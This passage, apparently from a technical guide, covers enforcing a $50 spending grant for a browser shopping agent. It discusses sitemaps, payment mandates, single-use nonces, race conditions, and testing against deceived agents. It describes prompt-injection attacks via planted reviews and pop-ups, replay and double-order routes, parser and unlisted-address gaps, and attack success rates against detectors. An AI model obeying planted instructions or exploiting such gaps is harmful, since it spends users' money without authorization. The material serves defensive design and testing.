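| Request to shop.example | Action | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| `GET /products/ink-black-12` | ViewProduct | Allow |
| `POST /basket` | UpdateBasket | Allow |
| `GET /checkout` | ViewCheckout | Allow |
| `POST /orders` | PlaceOrder | Allow if the total is at most $50 |
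| `POST /account/address` | ChangeAddress | Refuse |
| `POST /questions` | PostQuestion | Refuse |

The enforcement point releases a request only if the grant includes the action that the sitemap assigns to that request. If the action is PlaceOrder, the order total must also be no more than $50.

At checkout, the enforcement point reads the $48 total from the page and records it. When the agent clicks "Place order", the browser prepares `POST /orders`. The enforcement point holds the request, finds PlaceOrder in *S* and checks that $48 is within the $50 limit. Once the account, browser, site and time checks have also passed, it releases the request.

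The $47 cartridge brings the total to $53. The agent sends the same request, but the comparison fails and the order never leaves the browser. The shop has nothing to cancel, and the basket is still full, so the agent can swap the cartridge and try again.

A second check, at pay.example, should confirm that the amount on the payment page equals the total that the enforcement point released at the shop. Without this check, a faulty shop could display $48 and then request $480 from the payment company.

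Even a simple comparison can fail if the program parses the figure incorrectly. JavaScript's `parseFloat` function turns the text "1,048.00" into 1 because it stops at the comma. It turns "$1,048.00" into `NaN` ("not a number"), for which "greater than 50" and "at most 50" are both false. A rule written as "refuse if the total is greater than 50" would therefore let that order through, while "allow only if the total is at most 50" would block it. The enforcement point should also confirm that the currency is US dollars.

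### Stale and missing totals

The recorded total can be out of date when the agent places the order. Suppose the checkout page shows $48 for one cartridge. The agent raises the quantity to two and clicks "Place order" before the page updates. The enforcement point compares $48 with the limit, but the shop charges $90.

Meng and colleagues deal with this by making each action wait until the effects of the previous one have finished. Some shops help with this; Amazon, for example, disables the checkout button while it recalculates the total. For other sites, the researchers put a small program between the agent and the browser that slows down rapid changes. This reduces the risk from an agent acting too quickly, but it doesn't protect against a price change on the shop's own servers.

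Zhu and Wang's software checks a proposed action and issues a ticket tied to the current state, such as a record's version. Just before the action takes effect, the software reads the state again and refuses the ticket if anything relevant has changed. All 168 of their tests of this final step gave the expected result, but they ran on reference software, not live shops. In Ana's case, the order request would include an expected total of $48. The shop would compare that with its own total in the same step that creates the order, and refuse the order if they differed.

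Finding the right number on the page is also difficult. The Amazon example in CELLMATE reads the total from the fourth line of the order summary. If a shop added a line for gift wrapping, the fourth line might become the tax or the delivery charge, and an order over the limit could pass. Meng and colleagues recommend that developers mark the total with a name that stays the same when the page is redesigned.

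When there is no such mark and the request contains no total, Zingrillo and colleagues consider the limit unenforceable, because their system would have to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement or review might display a convincing lower one. CELLMATE's method is safer because a reviewer can't write inside the shop's order summary. It still depends on the shop's description being correct and on no other extension altering the page.

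### Requests that the sitemap misses

**GET requests that change data.** By convention, a GET request only reads data and a POST request may change it, but websites don't have to comply. An old online shop might place a repeat order whenever someone opens `/buy-again?order=881`. A check that allowed every GET request would let this order through. A sitemap can list the address as PlaceOrder because it maps requests by what they do, not just by method. SPIDES, the system by Zverev and colleagues, guards against such links by treating navigation as cautiously as clicking. Ana's enforcement point could instead allow only the GET addresses that shopping requires.

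**WebSockets.** A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that a page and a server can exchange messages without a new HTTP request each time. The check can examine the request that opens the connection but has no general way to interpret the messages that follow, which often use a format private to the site. Meng and colleagues leave this to future work. Ana's enforcement point should refuse WebSockets to shop.example unless the shop documents what they do. This may disable live chat. If the shop's page sends orders over a WebSocket, only the shop can enforce her limit.

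Suppose the shop adds a `POST /quick-order` address and forgets to list it in its sitemap. According to Meng and colleagues, CELLMATE falls back to the existing level of protection when a sitemap is incomplete, so Ana would have no spending limit on that address. Once the user has approved a sitemap for the site, COBRA rejects any request that doesn't match a permitted entry. Ana should choose COBRA's stricter rule, although her errand can fail whenever the shop changes its checkout.

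Writing the sitemap is a lot of work. Meng and colleagues listed 51 GitLab operations by hand, while GitLab documents roughly 190 in its programming interface. Zingrillo and colleagues built a tool, MESA, that explores a website and drafts a sitemap. Without human correction, the drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks on assorted websites and 18 of 26 on a copy of Reddit. Those figures measure whether the agent can do its job, but not how many dangerous operations the drafts missed. If a draft leaves out a price field, that field can't have a limit. The site's owner therefore needs to review MESA's drafts, and COBRA asks the user to approve the result again whenever it changes.

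Shop.example may never publish a sitemap. Some sites depend on showing ads to human visitors and have little reason to help agents. If neither the shop nor a trusted third party describes its requests, Ana is better off placing the order herself after the agent fills the basket.

### Named tools from the website

Websites can narrow the semantic gap by offering agents named operations instead of buttons. WebMCP, a proposed standard, lets a page register tools, each with a name, a description and a list of expected inputs. Developers can attach the tools to existing forms or write them as functions. Google is testing WebMCP in Chrome, and InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* reports that the trial began with Chrome 149. If Shop.example offered a `place_order` tool with the product, quantity and expected total as inputs, the enforcement point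 could read the total directly from the call.

However, WebMCP doesn't set a spending limit. A page can label a tool with `readOnlyHint`, which helps the agent decide when it can skip asking the user, or mark outside data with `untrustedContentHint`. The developer supplies these labels, and a careless or dishonest developer could label a purchase as read-only. InfoQ also notes that a tool can carry out the wrong action without an error if the business rule behind it is out of date. As long as the ordinary "Place order" button works, the agent can buy without the tool, so the request check is still necessary.

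Rich Authorization Requests, which the internet standard RFC 9396 defines, put the details into the permission itself. Many services let people authorize an app through OAuth, the system behind "allow this app to access your account" screens. Those permissions are often broad labels such as "payments". RFC 9396 adds a field called `authorization_details`, in which an app can request something far more specific:

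```json
[{
  "type": "shop_purchase",
  "locations": ["https://shop.example/api"],
  "actions": ["place_order"],
  "limit": {"currency": "USD", "max_total": "50.00"}
}]
```

The names `shop_purchase` and `limit` are invented, because the standard lets each service define its own types and their fields. The service shows Ana the request, issues a token if she agrees, and has to enforce the limit when the agent uses the token. This check is stronger than reading a total from a page, because the shop calculates the price itself. It works only where the shop offers such an interface, and the token doesn't restrict an agent that returns to the website and uses Ana's cookie.

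### Limits in the payment itself

A payment company can refuse an excessive charge even if every check in the browser has failed. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, defines signed permissions called mandates. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate covers how it may pay. Either kind can be open (it states limits) or closed (it approves one finished basket). AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists the limits a payment mandate can contain, including permitted payees, a range of amounts and a total budget for repeated use.

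AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the sequence for a purchase while the user is away. Applied to Ana's order, it would run as follows:

1. Ana approves open mandates on a trusted surface, a screen that no language model may operate. They name shop.example, set a maximum of $50 and include the public key of her agent's software.
2. The agent fills the basket, and the shop signs a record of the finished checkout, with the total of $48.
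3. The agent's software signs closed mandates that contain a digest of the shop's record.
4. The company that holds Ana's card details compares the payment with her limits before releasing a payment credential. The card network may check it too.
5. The shop confirms that the digest matches its own record and that the basket fits her limits, and the payment processor confirms that the credential is for this checkout.

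At $53, the company holding her card details would return an error instead of a credential. All these checks must run in ordinary code, even if the shop or the payment company uses a language model elsewhere. The shop's signature also removes the problem of stale totals, because changing the basket would change its digest.

AP2 comes close to Ana's grant for the purchase itself, but it doesn't govern anything else she can do at the shop, such as changing her address. The same company may also fill several roles, such as running the agent, the trusted surface and the store of card details. The independence of her limits then depends on how well that company separates those roles internally. The protocol is still developing, and AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2 and says further standards work will take place at the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind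 passkeys.

Stripe, a payment processor, offers a narrower tool, the Shared Payment Token, in private preview. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the token lets one seller charge a stored payment method up to a maximum amount before an expiry time. The seller never receives the card number, and the agent can cancel the token at any time. The sample record in *The Shared Payment Issued Token object* has a limit of $10, a lifetime of one day, and a field for the amount the seller has already charged.

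In Stripe's arrangement, the agent sets the maximum to match the transaction total. This protects Ana if shop.example tries to charge more than the agreed price or if someone steals the token, but it doesn't protect her from her own agent. A deceived model that has filled a $500 basket would produce a $500 token, unless separate software sets the maximum. Ana's issuer should therefore create the token, or at least fix the maximum at $50 before the agent can request a token.

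| Mechanism | Who sets Ana's limit | Who enforces it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| CELLMATE-style check | Ana, after a model proposes values | Software in her browser | Routes and totals missing from the sitemap |
| WebMCP | Nobody, unless another check reads the inputs | The enforcement point, if there is one | Purchases through ordinary buttons |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Ana, on the service's consent screen | The service | Actions that use her cookie instead of the token |
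| AP2 | Ana, on a trusted surface | The shop and the payment companies | Everything except the purchase |
| Shared Payment Token | The agent's software | Stripe | A wrong maximum, and everything except the payment |

Ana gets the best protection from combining a browser check with a payment limit. If the browser check misses the quick-order address, a payment token with a $50 maximum still blocks a $500 charge. The limit works only if the agent has no other way to pay, so Ana should remove any card saved at the shop before the errand.

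### Files that ask agents to comply

Some proposals let a website publish rules but provide no way to enforce them. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file called `agent-permissions.json`, in which a website can forbid clicks on certain elements, limit how often an agent may click a "Post" button, or require a person's confirmation before the agent follows links. The website can also include rules in plain language, such as a ban on sending direct messages, and point agents to an API they should use instead.

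This file is modeled on `robots.txt`, which websites have used since 1994 to tell search engines which pages not to visit. The major search engines generally obey it, but programs that copy content in bulk often don't. Marro and colleagues expect many agents to comply if given clear rules, so websites could concentrate on blocking the rest. That would help sites that now block all automated visitors, including useful ones.

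The file doesn't protect Ana from a deceived model. It contains the shop's rules but not her $50 limit, and if the model reads it as text, those rules are as weak as any other rule in a prompt. Her enforcement point could read the file itself and apply the rules that software can check. Even then, a ban on clicking an element with a certain name is weak, like any rule about clicks, because the agent may be able to submit the same form by pressing Enter. For anything that could cost her money, the shop's rule would work better if it described the request that places the order.

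## Making the grant work only once

A $50 limit on each order doesn't limit how many orders the agent places. Meng and colleagues give the example of a policy that lets an agent check out a cart under $50. The agent could check out two $49 carts and spend $98 without breaking the policy. CELLMATE can therefore also count the requests that match a policy and refuse any beyond a preset number. Ana's grant needs a similar count, because a planted review could cause the agent to order the ink twice.

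### A copied grant stays valid

The signature on the grant can't prevent a second order. The signature check uses only the issuer's public key, the bytes of the grant and the signature. None of these changes when the agent buys something, so the check gives the same result every time, for the original grant and for any copy. The field `uses: 1` states the limit, but the enforcement point has to keep its own record of the nonces it has accepted to enforce it.

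Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, simulated this problem for the first version of AP2, the payment protocol that uses signed mandates. A verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none of their attacks. A verifier that also kept a registry of used nonces and checked each mandate's context, such as the merchant, stopped all of them. The perfect score mostly confirms that the design works as intended, since looking up a nonce in the registry gives a definite answer. The registry alone did not stop an attacker from redirecting a mandate to the wrong merchant, so Ana's grant still needs its account, browser and site checks. AP2 added defences against replay in version 0.2, released in April 2026, according to *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026).

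The same mistake has appeared in x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web content by attaching a signed payment to a request. Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol*, found that if a server didn't record a payment before releasing the content, someone could send the same payment *n* times and receive the content *n* times. In a live test, they obtained the content 248 times with one payment.

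The enforcement point has to store used nonces durably. If it kept them only in memory, restarting the browser would erase them, and Ana's grant would work again until 14:15. CELLMATE stores its counter in Chrome's extension storage, which survives a restart but not the removal of the extension. If Ana's enforcement point loses its record of used nonces, the issuer should switch to a new signing key and the enforcement point should stop trusting the old one. Every earlier grant then fails, and Ana can approve a new one immediately.

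### The request that uses up the grant

Buying ink takes many requests, most of which load pages or fill the basket. If the first request used up the grant, the agent could not open a second page. CELLMATE avoids this by counting only requests that match the relevant action, here PlaceOrder. Ana pays on another site, so one use of her grant must cover both an order that the shop accepts and the payment for that order.

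| Event | Effect on the grant |
|---|---|
| The agent searches the shop and fills the basket | None |
| The agent sends the order | Reserves the one use |
| pay.example charges $48 for that order | Part of the same use |
| The bank declines a card, and Ana pays for the same order with another | Part of the same use |
| The shop sends the order in two parcels | Part of the same use |
| The shop rejects the order and confirms that it created nothing | Makes the use available again |
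| Ana cancels the order and wants a different cartridge | None, so she needs a new grant |

The enforcement point can link the payment to the order through the shop's order number. It then allows only one successful payment for that number, at the total it has already checked. Some shops take payment before they create an order. For those shops, the payment request has to reserve the grant's single use, because it is the first step that can cost Ana money.

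An agent might also split one large action into several small ones to stay under a limit. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) proposes a system that sets aside part of a risk budget before each agent action. If an agent splits a refund into five smaller ones, the system counts all five against the same budget. Ana's grant is simpler because it allows only one order, so the agent can't split a $96 purchase into two $48 orders.

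### Reserve, send and record

The enforcement point could handle an order with the following procedure. A nonce it has never seen counts as `FREE`. "Atomically" means that no other program can act on the record during the step.

```text
use(grant, order):
    if signature, expiry, account, browser, site or total is wrong:
        refuse

    atomically:                                # reserve
        if record[grant.nonce] is not FREE: refuse
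        record[grant.nonce] = RESERVED

    atomically:                                # check again
        if the grant has expired or Ana has revoked it:
            record[grant.nonce] = VOID
            refuse
        record[grant.nonce] = SENT

    reply = send(order)                        # act

    if reply confirms the order:  record[grant.nonce] = DONE
    else if reply rejects it:     record[grant.nonce] = FREE
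    else:                         record[grant.nonce] = UNKNOWN
```

The record distinguishes `RESERVED` from `SENT` in case the software crashes. If the software restarts and finds `RESERVED`, the order never left the browser, and the enforcement point can safely release the grant. If it finds `SENT`, the shop may have received the order, so the software must treat the outcome as unknown. This works only if the enforcement point writes `SENT` to disk before it sends the order.

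### Two tabs at once

Suppose the checkout page loads slowly, and the agent opens a second tab and tries again there. Both tabs present Ana's grant at almost the same moment. If the enforcement point reads the record in one step and writes to it in another, this can happen:

| Step | Tab A | Tab B | Nonce in the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the nonce and finds nothing | | No |
| 2 | | Looks up the nonce and finds nothing | No |
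| 3 | Writes the nonce | | Yes |
| 4 | | Writes the same nonce | Yes |
| 5 | Sends the $48 order | Sends the $48 order | Yes |

Ana pays $96, although each tab followed the rule. Afterwards the record contains one used nonce, so it doesn't even reveal the mistake.

An atomic reservation combines the lookup and the write. The enforcement point asks the store to add the nonce only if it is absent, and the store reports whether it did:

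| Step | Tab A | Tab B | Nonce in the record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks to add the nonce and succeeds | | Yes |
| 2 | | Asks to add the nonce and fails | Yes |
| 3 | Sends the $48 order | Receives a refusal | Yes |

If tab B had asked first, it would have placed the order instead, and Ana would still have paid once. Lan and colleagues used a store with a command of this kind. Their whole check took about 3.7 milliseconds at 10,000 requests a second, including about 1 millisecond for the nonce registry. Chrome's extension storage has separate commands for reading and writing, so an extension that relies on it has to queue reservations and finish each one before starting the next.

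The gap between reading and writing may last only a few milliseconds, but a deceived agent can open many tabs, and several agents can share one permission. Aviv and colleagues rate the risk of mandate reuse in AP2 at 6.3 out of 10 when a single agent does it repeatedly, and at 6.7 when several agents can do it at once. Both scores assume no added defences.

### When the connection drops

Suppose the enforcement point sends the order and the connection fails before a reply arrives. The order may have been lost on the way to the shop, or the shop may have accepted it and the confirmation may have been lost on the way back. On Ana's laptop, the two cases look identical. The result depends on when the enforcement point marks the grant as spent:

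| Rule | If the order never arrived | If the shop accepted the order |
|---|---|---|
| Mark it spent before sending | Ana has no ink and has to approve another grant | Correct |
| Mark it spent after confirmation | Correct, and the agent can try again | The agent can order again, and Ana pays $96 |
| Hold it as "outcome unknown" and ask the shop | Correct, after a delay | Correct, after a delay |

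If the enforcement point can only mark the grant as spent before or after sending the request, it should do so before. This can waste an approval, but Ana can approve again in a few seconds, whereas marking the grant afterwards can result in her being charged twice. Recording the outcome as unknown avoids both errors if the shop gives a reliable answer. Until it does, the enforcement point has to refuse the grant as if it were spent.

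The shop's answer can be wrong if the enforcement point checks too soon. The shop may report that it has no such order while the request is still waiting in a queue. If it processes the request a few seconds later, a retry produces a second order. To prevent this, the shop needs a way to search for that particular attempt and, if it finds nothing, to reject the attempt if it arrives later. Many shops probably offer only an order history page. The enforcement point can treat a matching order there as confirmation, but it can't treat a missing one as proof that nothing happened. If the order is missing, Ana should check with the shop before she approves anything else.

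The enforcement point should make this enquiry itself. A deceived model could report that the order failed and request a new grant. That grant would have a new nonce, so it would pass the single-use check. The issuer should refuse to sign another grant for the same errand while the outcome of an earlier one is unknown, unless Ana explicitly overrides the refusal.

### Retries that return the first result

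The shop can make retries safe by making order requests idempotent, so sending a request several times has the same effect as sending it once. The enforcement point attaches a unique key to the order. When the shop accepts the order, it saves the key and the confirmation in the same step. If the same request arrives again, the shop returns the saved confirmation without creating another order.

For Ana's order, the key could be a digest of the grant. After the connection drops, the enforcement point resends the same order with the same key. The shop creates the order if the first attempt never arrived, and otherwise returns the original order number. If the first attempt was only delayed in a queue, the shop still creates just one order, because the key is already in use when it processes the second copy.

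Vuppala's access-request assistant, described in Biometric Update, works this way. If the system saves a request but the reply times out, an identical retry from the same authenticated caller returns the original tracking number. A request for a different dashboard or a higher level of access needs a new confirmation from the user. Similarly, if the agent resends the key with two cartridges instead of one, the shop should refuse the request, because returning the old confirmation would suggest that it had accepted the change.

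The enforcement point can treat the agent the same way. If the agent repeats an order that has already succeeded, a reply with the original order number is more useful than a bare refusal, because the agent has no reason to look for another way to buy the ink. But if the shop doesn't support keys, the enforcement point should never resend an order automatically.

### One budget for several orders

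Ana's grant covers one order, but she might instead want to let the agents on her laptop and desktop spend a combined $100 on printer supplies over a month. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) describes a way to do this. This Internet-Draft is an individual proposal that the Internet Engineering Task Force has not endorsed. Schrock published the current revision on 9 September 2026, and it expires on 13 March 2027.

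The design has two parts, a signed receipt and a shared store. The receipt fixes the permitted actions, the budget, the expiry time and the holder. The store tracks how much of the budget is reserved and how much is consumed, so that

remaining = total − consumed − reserved.

An order goes through three stages. The software first reserves the amount. Just before it sends the order, it moves the amount from "reserved" to "consumed". After that, it records the outcome. With a $100 budget and two orders of $48, the store might change as follows:

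| Event | Reserved | Consumed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana approves the budget | $0 | $0 | $100 |
| The laptop reserves an order | $48 | $0 | $52 |
| The desktop reserves an order | $96 | $0 | $4 |
| The laptop sends its order | $48 | $48 | $4 |
| The laptop's connection drops | $48 | $48 | $4 |
| The desktop crashes before sending, and its deadline passes | $0 | $48 | $52 |

The laptop's $48 stays consumed because the shop may have accepted the order. The desktop's $48 becomes available again because the store shows that the order never left. The store keeps a record of the abandoned attempt so nobody can revive it under the same identifier. Working out what happened to unfinished orders is called reconciliation. Each reservation has a deadline for sending, so a crashed agent can't tie up the money indefinitely.

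Schrock's draft is stricter than the procedure for Ana's single order. It has no step that returns money to the budget once an order has been sent, even if the shop clearly rejects the order. That makes the accounting safer, but a few declined orders could use up Ana's monthly budget without buying anything.

All the enforcement points need to share one store. If the laptop and the desktop each kept their own, each would start with $100, and together they could spend $200. Comparing the two stores that evening would reveal the overspending too late to prevent it. The draft therefore requires anyone who can't provide a shared store either to restrict the receipt to one machine or to describe the budget as a limit per machine. The `browser_key` in Ana's single-use grant already restricts it to her laptop's browser profile, so a store on that laptop is enough.

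A shared store also prevents helpers from together spending more than the agent's budget. If Ana's agent has $100 and gives two helpers $50 each, the store deducts both amounts before the helpers can spend anything, which leaves nothing for a third helper.

The draft doesn't stop two separate orders for the same ink if each has its own identifier and fits the budget. Ana may want a second order if she buys supplies monthly. But for a one-off purchase, the software needs an additional record of the action itself, which Schrock recommends wherever an action must happen only once.

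Schrock's reference software implements only part of the design, and its format predates the current draft. Its developers have tested it for overspending, replays and simultaneous orders, and they included a deliberately non-atomic store to confirm that their tests could detect a race condition. But nobody has built an independent version, and there is no record of its use in production. Ana can use the design as a guide to the cases a spending store has to handle, but she can't rely on it as a finished product.

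### Expiry and cancellation

Ana's grant expires at 14:15. If the agent sends the order at 14:14:58 and the shop confirms it five seconds later, the order should count as valid. After expiry, the enforcement point has to block new orders but still record the result of one already sent. It should check the time against its own clock, since a deceived agent could supply a false time.

The record of a used nonce must last longer than the grant. If the enforcement point deleted the nonce at 14:10, the agent could use the grant again for the next five minutes. Li and colleagues set the same condition for x402 payments, where the server must keep a record of each payment for longer than it would accept that payment. Lan and colleagues suggest allowing about five seconds for differences between machines' clocks, which would mean keeping the nonce for at least five seconds after the grant expires.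 Large payment systems delete old nonces to save space, but Ana's browser could keep hers for years without taking up noticeable space.

Ana may also change her mind before 14:15, so she should be able to revoke the grant from the trusted interface. Revoking it marks the nonce as `VOID` in the same record. If the agent is placing the order at that moment and `VOID` is recorded first, the enforcement point refuses to send the order. If `SENT` is recorded first, it is too late to revoke the grant, and Ana has to cancel the order with the shop.

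The procedure checks for revocation again just before sending because a revocation can arrive after the reservation. Schrock's draft requires this second check, but the reference software doesn't perform it yet. When several machines share a budget, the check has to read the common store, because a minute-old copy of the revocation list could let an order through after Ana had cancelled it.

In the draft, the signed receipt specifies one of two modes for revoking a shared budget when the agent has already passed some of it to helpers. Under "direct" revocation, helpers keep the money they have received. Under "cascade" revocation, they can't start any new orders. Ana should choose cascade, because someone who presses "Stop" presumably wants all the spending to stop.

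### Changes between approval and action

A grant can still be unused, unexpired and unrevoked after the facts behind it have changed. Suppose the enforcement point checks Ana's basket at 14:08 and finds one cartridge, a total of $48 and her home address. Before the order is sent, a script on the page raises the quantity to two, so the order no longer matches what was checked.

Chen's system deals with this in three steps. It works out how much of the risk budget an action needs (quote), reserves that amount and issues a token for the action (bind), and has the software that performs the action check the token again (commit). The token contains a digest of the recorded facts that the decision relied on, the exact action, the position in the budget ledger, the version of the rules and an expiry time. If any of these no longer match, the token lapses, and the system has to assess the action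 again or fall back on a safer one, such as saving a draft for a person to approve.

For Ana's order, the enforcement point could create such a token when it reserves the nonce. The digest should cover the account, the items, the quantities, the delivery address and the total. It shouldn't cover the whole page, because a new advertisement or review would then cancel the order. When the quantity changes to two, the digests differ and the token lapses. The enforcement point has sent nothing, so it releases the nonce and checks the new basket. Two cartridges cost $90 with delivery, which is over the $50 limit in Ana's grant, so it refuses the order. If the shop had instead raised the total to $49, the new check would pass without another approval from Ana.

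The token detects changes only in the facts that the software reads again, so it misses a new price on the shop's server while the page still displays $48. Schrock makes the same point about reservations, which hold money in the budget but don't keep outside facts current. Acting quickly after the check reduces the risk, but the risk remains unless the shop itself compares the totals.

Some changes concern people rather than prices. In Vuppala's example, an employee may have moved to another customer's account by the time a manager approves her access, so the service that grants access rechecks that she is eligible and that the manager still has authority over the dashboard. If she has moved, the service pauses the request for review. Ana's order could need a similar pause if she changes her saved delivery address herself while the agent is shopping. She may want the new address used for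 this order, but the enforcement point can't verify that, so it should prompt her before it sends the order.

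## Testing the boundary and finding what it leaves open

To find out whether Ana's grant holds, a tester should assume the model is hostile and replace it with a script. The script has the same browser access as the agent and requests one forbidden action after another. The tester then checks the shop's own records to see whether any of those actions took effect.

### Testing without the model

Suppose the tester keeps the model in the test and plants a review with instructions to order $500 of ink. The model ignores the review and buys one cartridge. No forbidden request has reached the enforcement point, so the result would be the same if it were switched off. The tester has learned how the model responded to this review, but not whether the boundary would block a forbidden order.

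The test script needs access to everything a deceived agent could use, including the agent's tools, its copy of the grant and any number of tabs. It should start without the issuer's key or control of the trusted interface, and try to get both.

The enforcement point's log is weak evidence, because faulty software can record a refusal after the request has left the browser. A shop's page can also display an error after the shop has accepted the order. The tester should check the order list, the saved address and the payment record. These checks require a replica of the shop.

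Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes such a replica for Chrome's browser agent. The replica contains thousands of simulated websites, which a local proxy serves when the agent opens a real address. Every run starts from the same clean state. Google's engineers kept the real addresses because a model may act differently when a page looks like a test. A script acts the same either way, so Ana's replica can look crude as long as its account, order and payment requests work like the real ones. The tester can check frames and tabs with Roesner and Kohlbrenner's published test websites, which need two separate domains.

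### A test for each limit

Before each test, the script should place the normal $48 order with a valid grant. If that order fails, the script is broken and a blocked attack would prove nothing. Once the order succeeds, the tester resets the shop, issues a new grant and changes one thing.

| Limit | What the script does | Expected result | What a failure would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed terms | Changes "50.00" to "500.00" in the grant and orders two cartridges for $90 | No order | The enforcement point uses the record without verifying its signature |
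| Amount | Orders the $47 cartridge, which costs $53 with delivery, under the genuine grant | No order | The check reads the wrong total or leaves out delivery |
| Account | Switches to the office account and orders the $42 cartridge | No order in either account | The check relies on a name displayed on the page |
| Browser | Uses a copy of the grant on a second computer | No order | The grant works for whoever holds it |
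| Sites | Opens `shop.example.refunds.example` directly, then through a redirect from the shop | No request in that site's log | The address pattern is too loose, or the check ignores redirects |
| Effect | Changes the saved delivery address | The old address remains | Permission to buy includes other changes, or the sitemap misses this request |
| Single use | Sends the order from two tabs at once | Exactly one order | The software looks up the nonce and records it in separate steps |
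| Expiry | Sends its first order at 14:16 | No order | The software ignores the expiry time or accepts the agent's clock |

A test can also pass for the wrong reason. The second computer must be signed in to Ana's personal account and trust the same issuer, or the order will fail because one of these conditions isn't met. The expiry test needs an unused grant, and the single-use test has to finish before 14:15. The tester should confirm that the limit under test caused each refusal.

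Each purchase test should cover every route to an order, including the "Place order" button, the Enter key, a "Buy again" link and a request that the script sends directly. In the ActPlane comparison, several checks that had worked on open violations failed against hidden routes. The tester should also restart the browser between the reservation and the order, since this may make a used grant valid again.

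### Tasks that should succeed

A system that blocks everything would give the expected result in seven of the eight tests, all except the one for single use. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) came close to building such a system in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* when they retrained a detector on their own attack pages, which showed pop-ups that looked harmless but led to an attacker's site. The share of attacks that succeeded against a browser agent fell from 87.0% to zero, but the share of harmless pop-ups that the detector flagged rose from 1.1% to 76.7%.

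Another detector, PromptGuard, discards any document it flags, including the information the agent needed. Under one attack, the agent it protected completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026).

For Ana's grant, each of these errands should end with exactly one order:

- The agent orders the usual cartridge for $48.
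- The order comes to exactly $50.00, which the grant allows.
- The bank declines one card, and Ana pays for the same order with another.
- A new advertisement appears on the checkout page just before the agent orders.
- The connection drops after the shop accepts the order, and the enforcement point recovers the order number.

The tester should run these errands with the real model as well as with a script, because the model may take a legitimate route through the shop that the script's author didn't think of.

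### Four measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden effects completed | Forbidden effects in the site's records, divided by forbidden actions requested | Counting the model's refusals as blocked requests |
| Valid tasks blocked | Tasks that succeed without the boundary but fail with it, divided by all those that succeed without it | Blaming the boundary for the model's own failures |
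| Approvals per task | All approval requests, divided by completed tasks | Leaving out requests from abandoned tasks |
| Added delay | Median time with the boundary minus median time without it | Mixing the software's delay with the time Ana takes to read |

A developer can improve any one of these by making the others worse. If the software asked Ana to approve each of the dozen turns of her errand, it might complete few forbidden actions, but she would soon stop reading the requests. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a guard called DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task, was among the few defences that noticeably reduced attacks, but it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 browser-agent runs on harmless pages.

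### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. For 300 trials,

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

Even if 300 trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. The 95% upper confidence bound after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n* for large *n*, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials.

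The trials are rarely independent. Help Net Security reports an experiment in which researchers used two automated tools to attack the same small model. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse, with up to 19 of 40 tasks hijacked, compared with 11 of 40 for the other. The researchers partly blame repetition, because a tool that finds a working trick tends to reword it thousands of times. A vendor that reports thousands of attacks may therefore have only a few different ones. The 40 tasks were known weak spots, so the hijacking rates don't apply more widely.

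The bound also assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test, but an attacker can deliberately change them. When Zhang and colleagues tested fixed pop-up attacks on a browser agent protected by SnapGuard, a detector that inspects screenshots, the attacks succeeded 15.9% of the time. The success rate rose to 80.6% when the researchers let an attacking model revise each pop-up for up to ten rounds using SnapGuard's feedback.

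Ordinary code has a similar weakness. If the enforcement point misreads totals that contain a comma, 300 random orders for ink under $100 will never reveal the error, but an attacker who discovers it can exploit it every time. Repeating an identical order 300 times would also add almost nothing. The tester should vary the inputs and concentrate on awkward ones, such as missing totals, foreign currencies and duplicate fields.

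### Attack rates for browser agents in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports attacks by professional testers in 129 browser scenarios, each with a program that checked whether the attack had worked. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports tests of seven models with instructions taken mostly from real websites. The researchers first replayed each instruction unchanged, then had other models revise it after every failure.

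| Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 with thinking on | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | None | 3.70% of attempts, in 11 scenarios |
| Anthropic, same model and attacks | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | Auto mode | None |
| Chen and colleagues, unchanged instructions | 1 in each of 1,024 tasks | None added | 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks |
| Chen and colleagues, revised instructions | Up to 64 in each of 1,024 tasks | None added | 30.66% to 95.41% of tasks |
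| Zhang and colleagues, revised pop-ups against a small open model | Up to 10 rounds of revision for each page | 11 defences, tested separately | Over 90% of runs on average |

Auto mode has one safeguard that looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads and another that blocks actions that seem dangerous. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took the zero as a sign that the problem might be over.

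Zero successful attacks in 1,290 attempts with safeguards is a strong result, but the true failure rate could be higher than that number of attempts suggests because the ten attempts in each scenario are not independent. Without safeguards, the successes fell in only 11 scenarios, whereas independent attempts at the same rate would have produced at least one success in about 40. If each scenario counts as one trial, the upper 95% bound on the failure rate is about 2.3%. This bound also relies on treating the 129 hand-picked scenarios as a random sample of future attacks.

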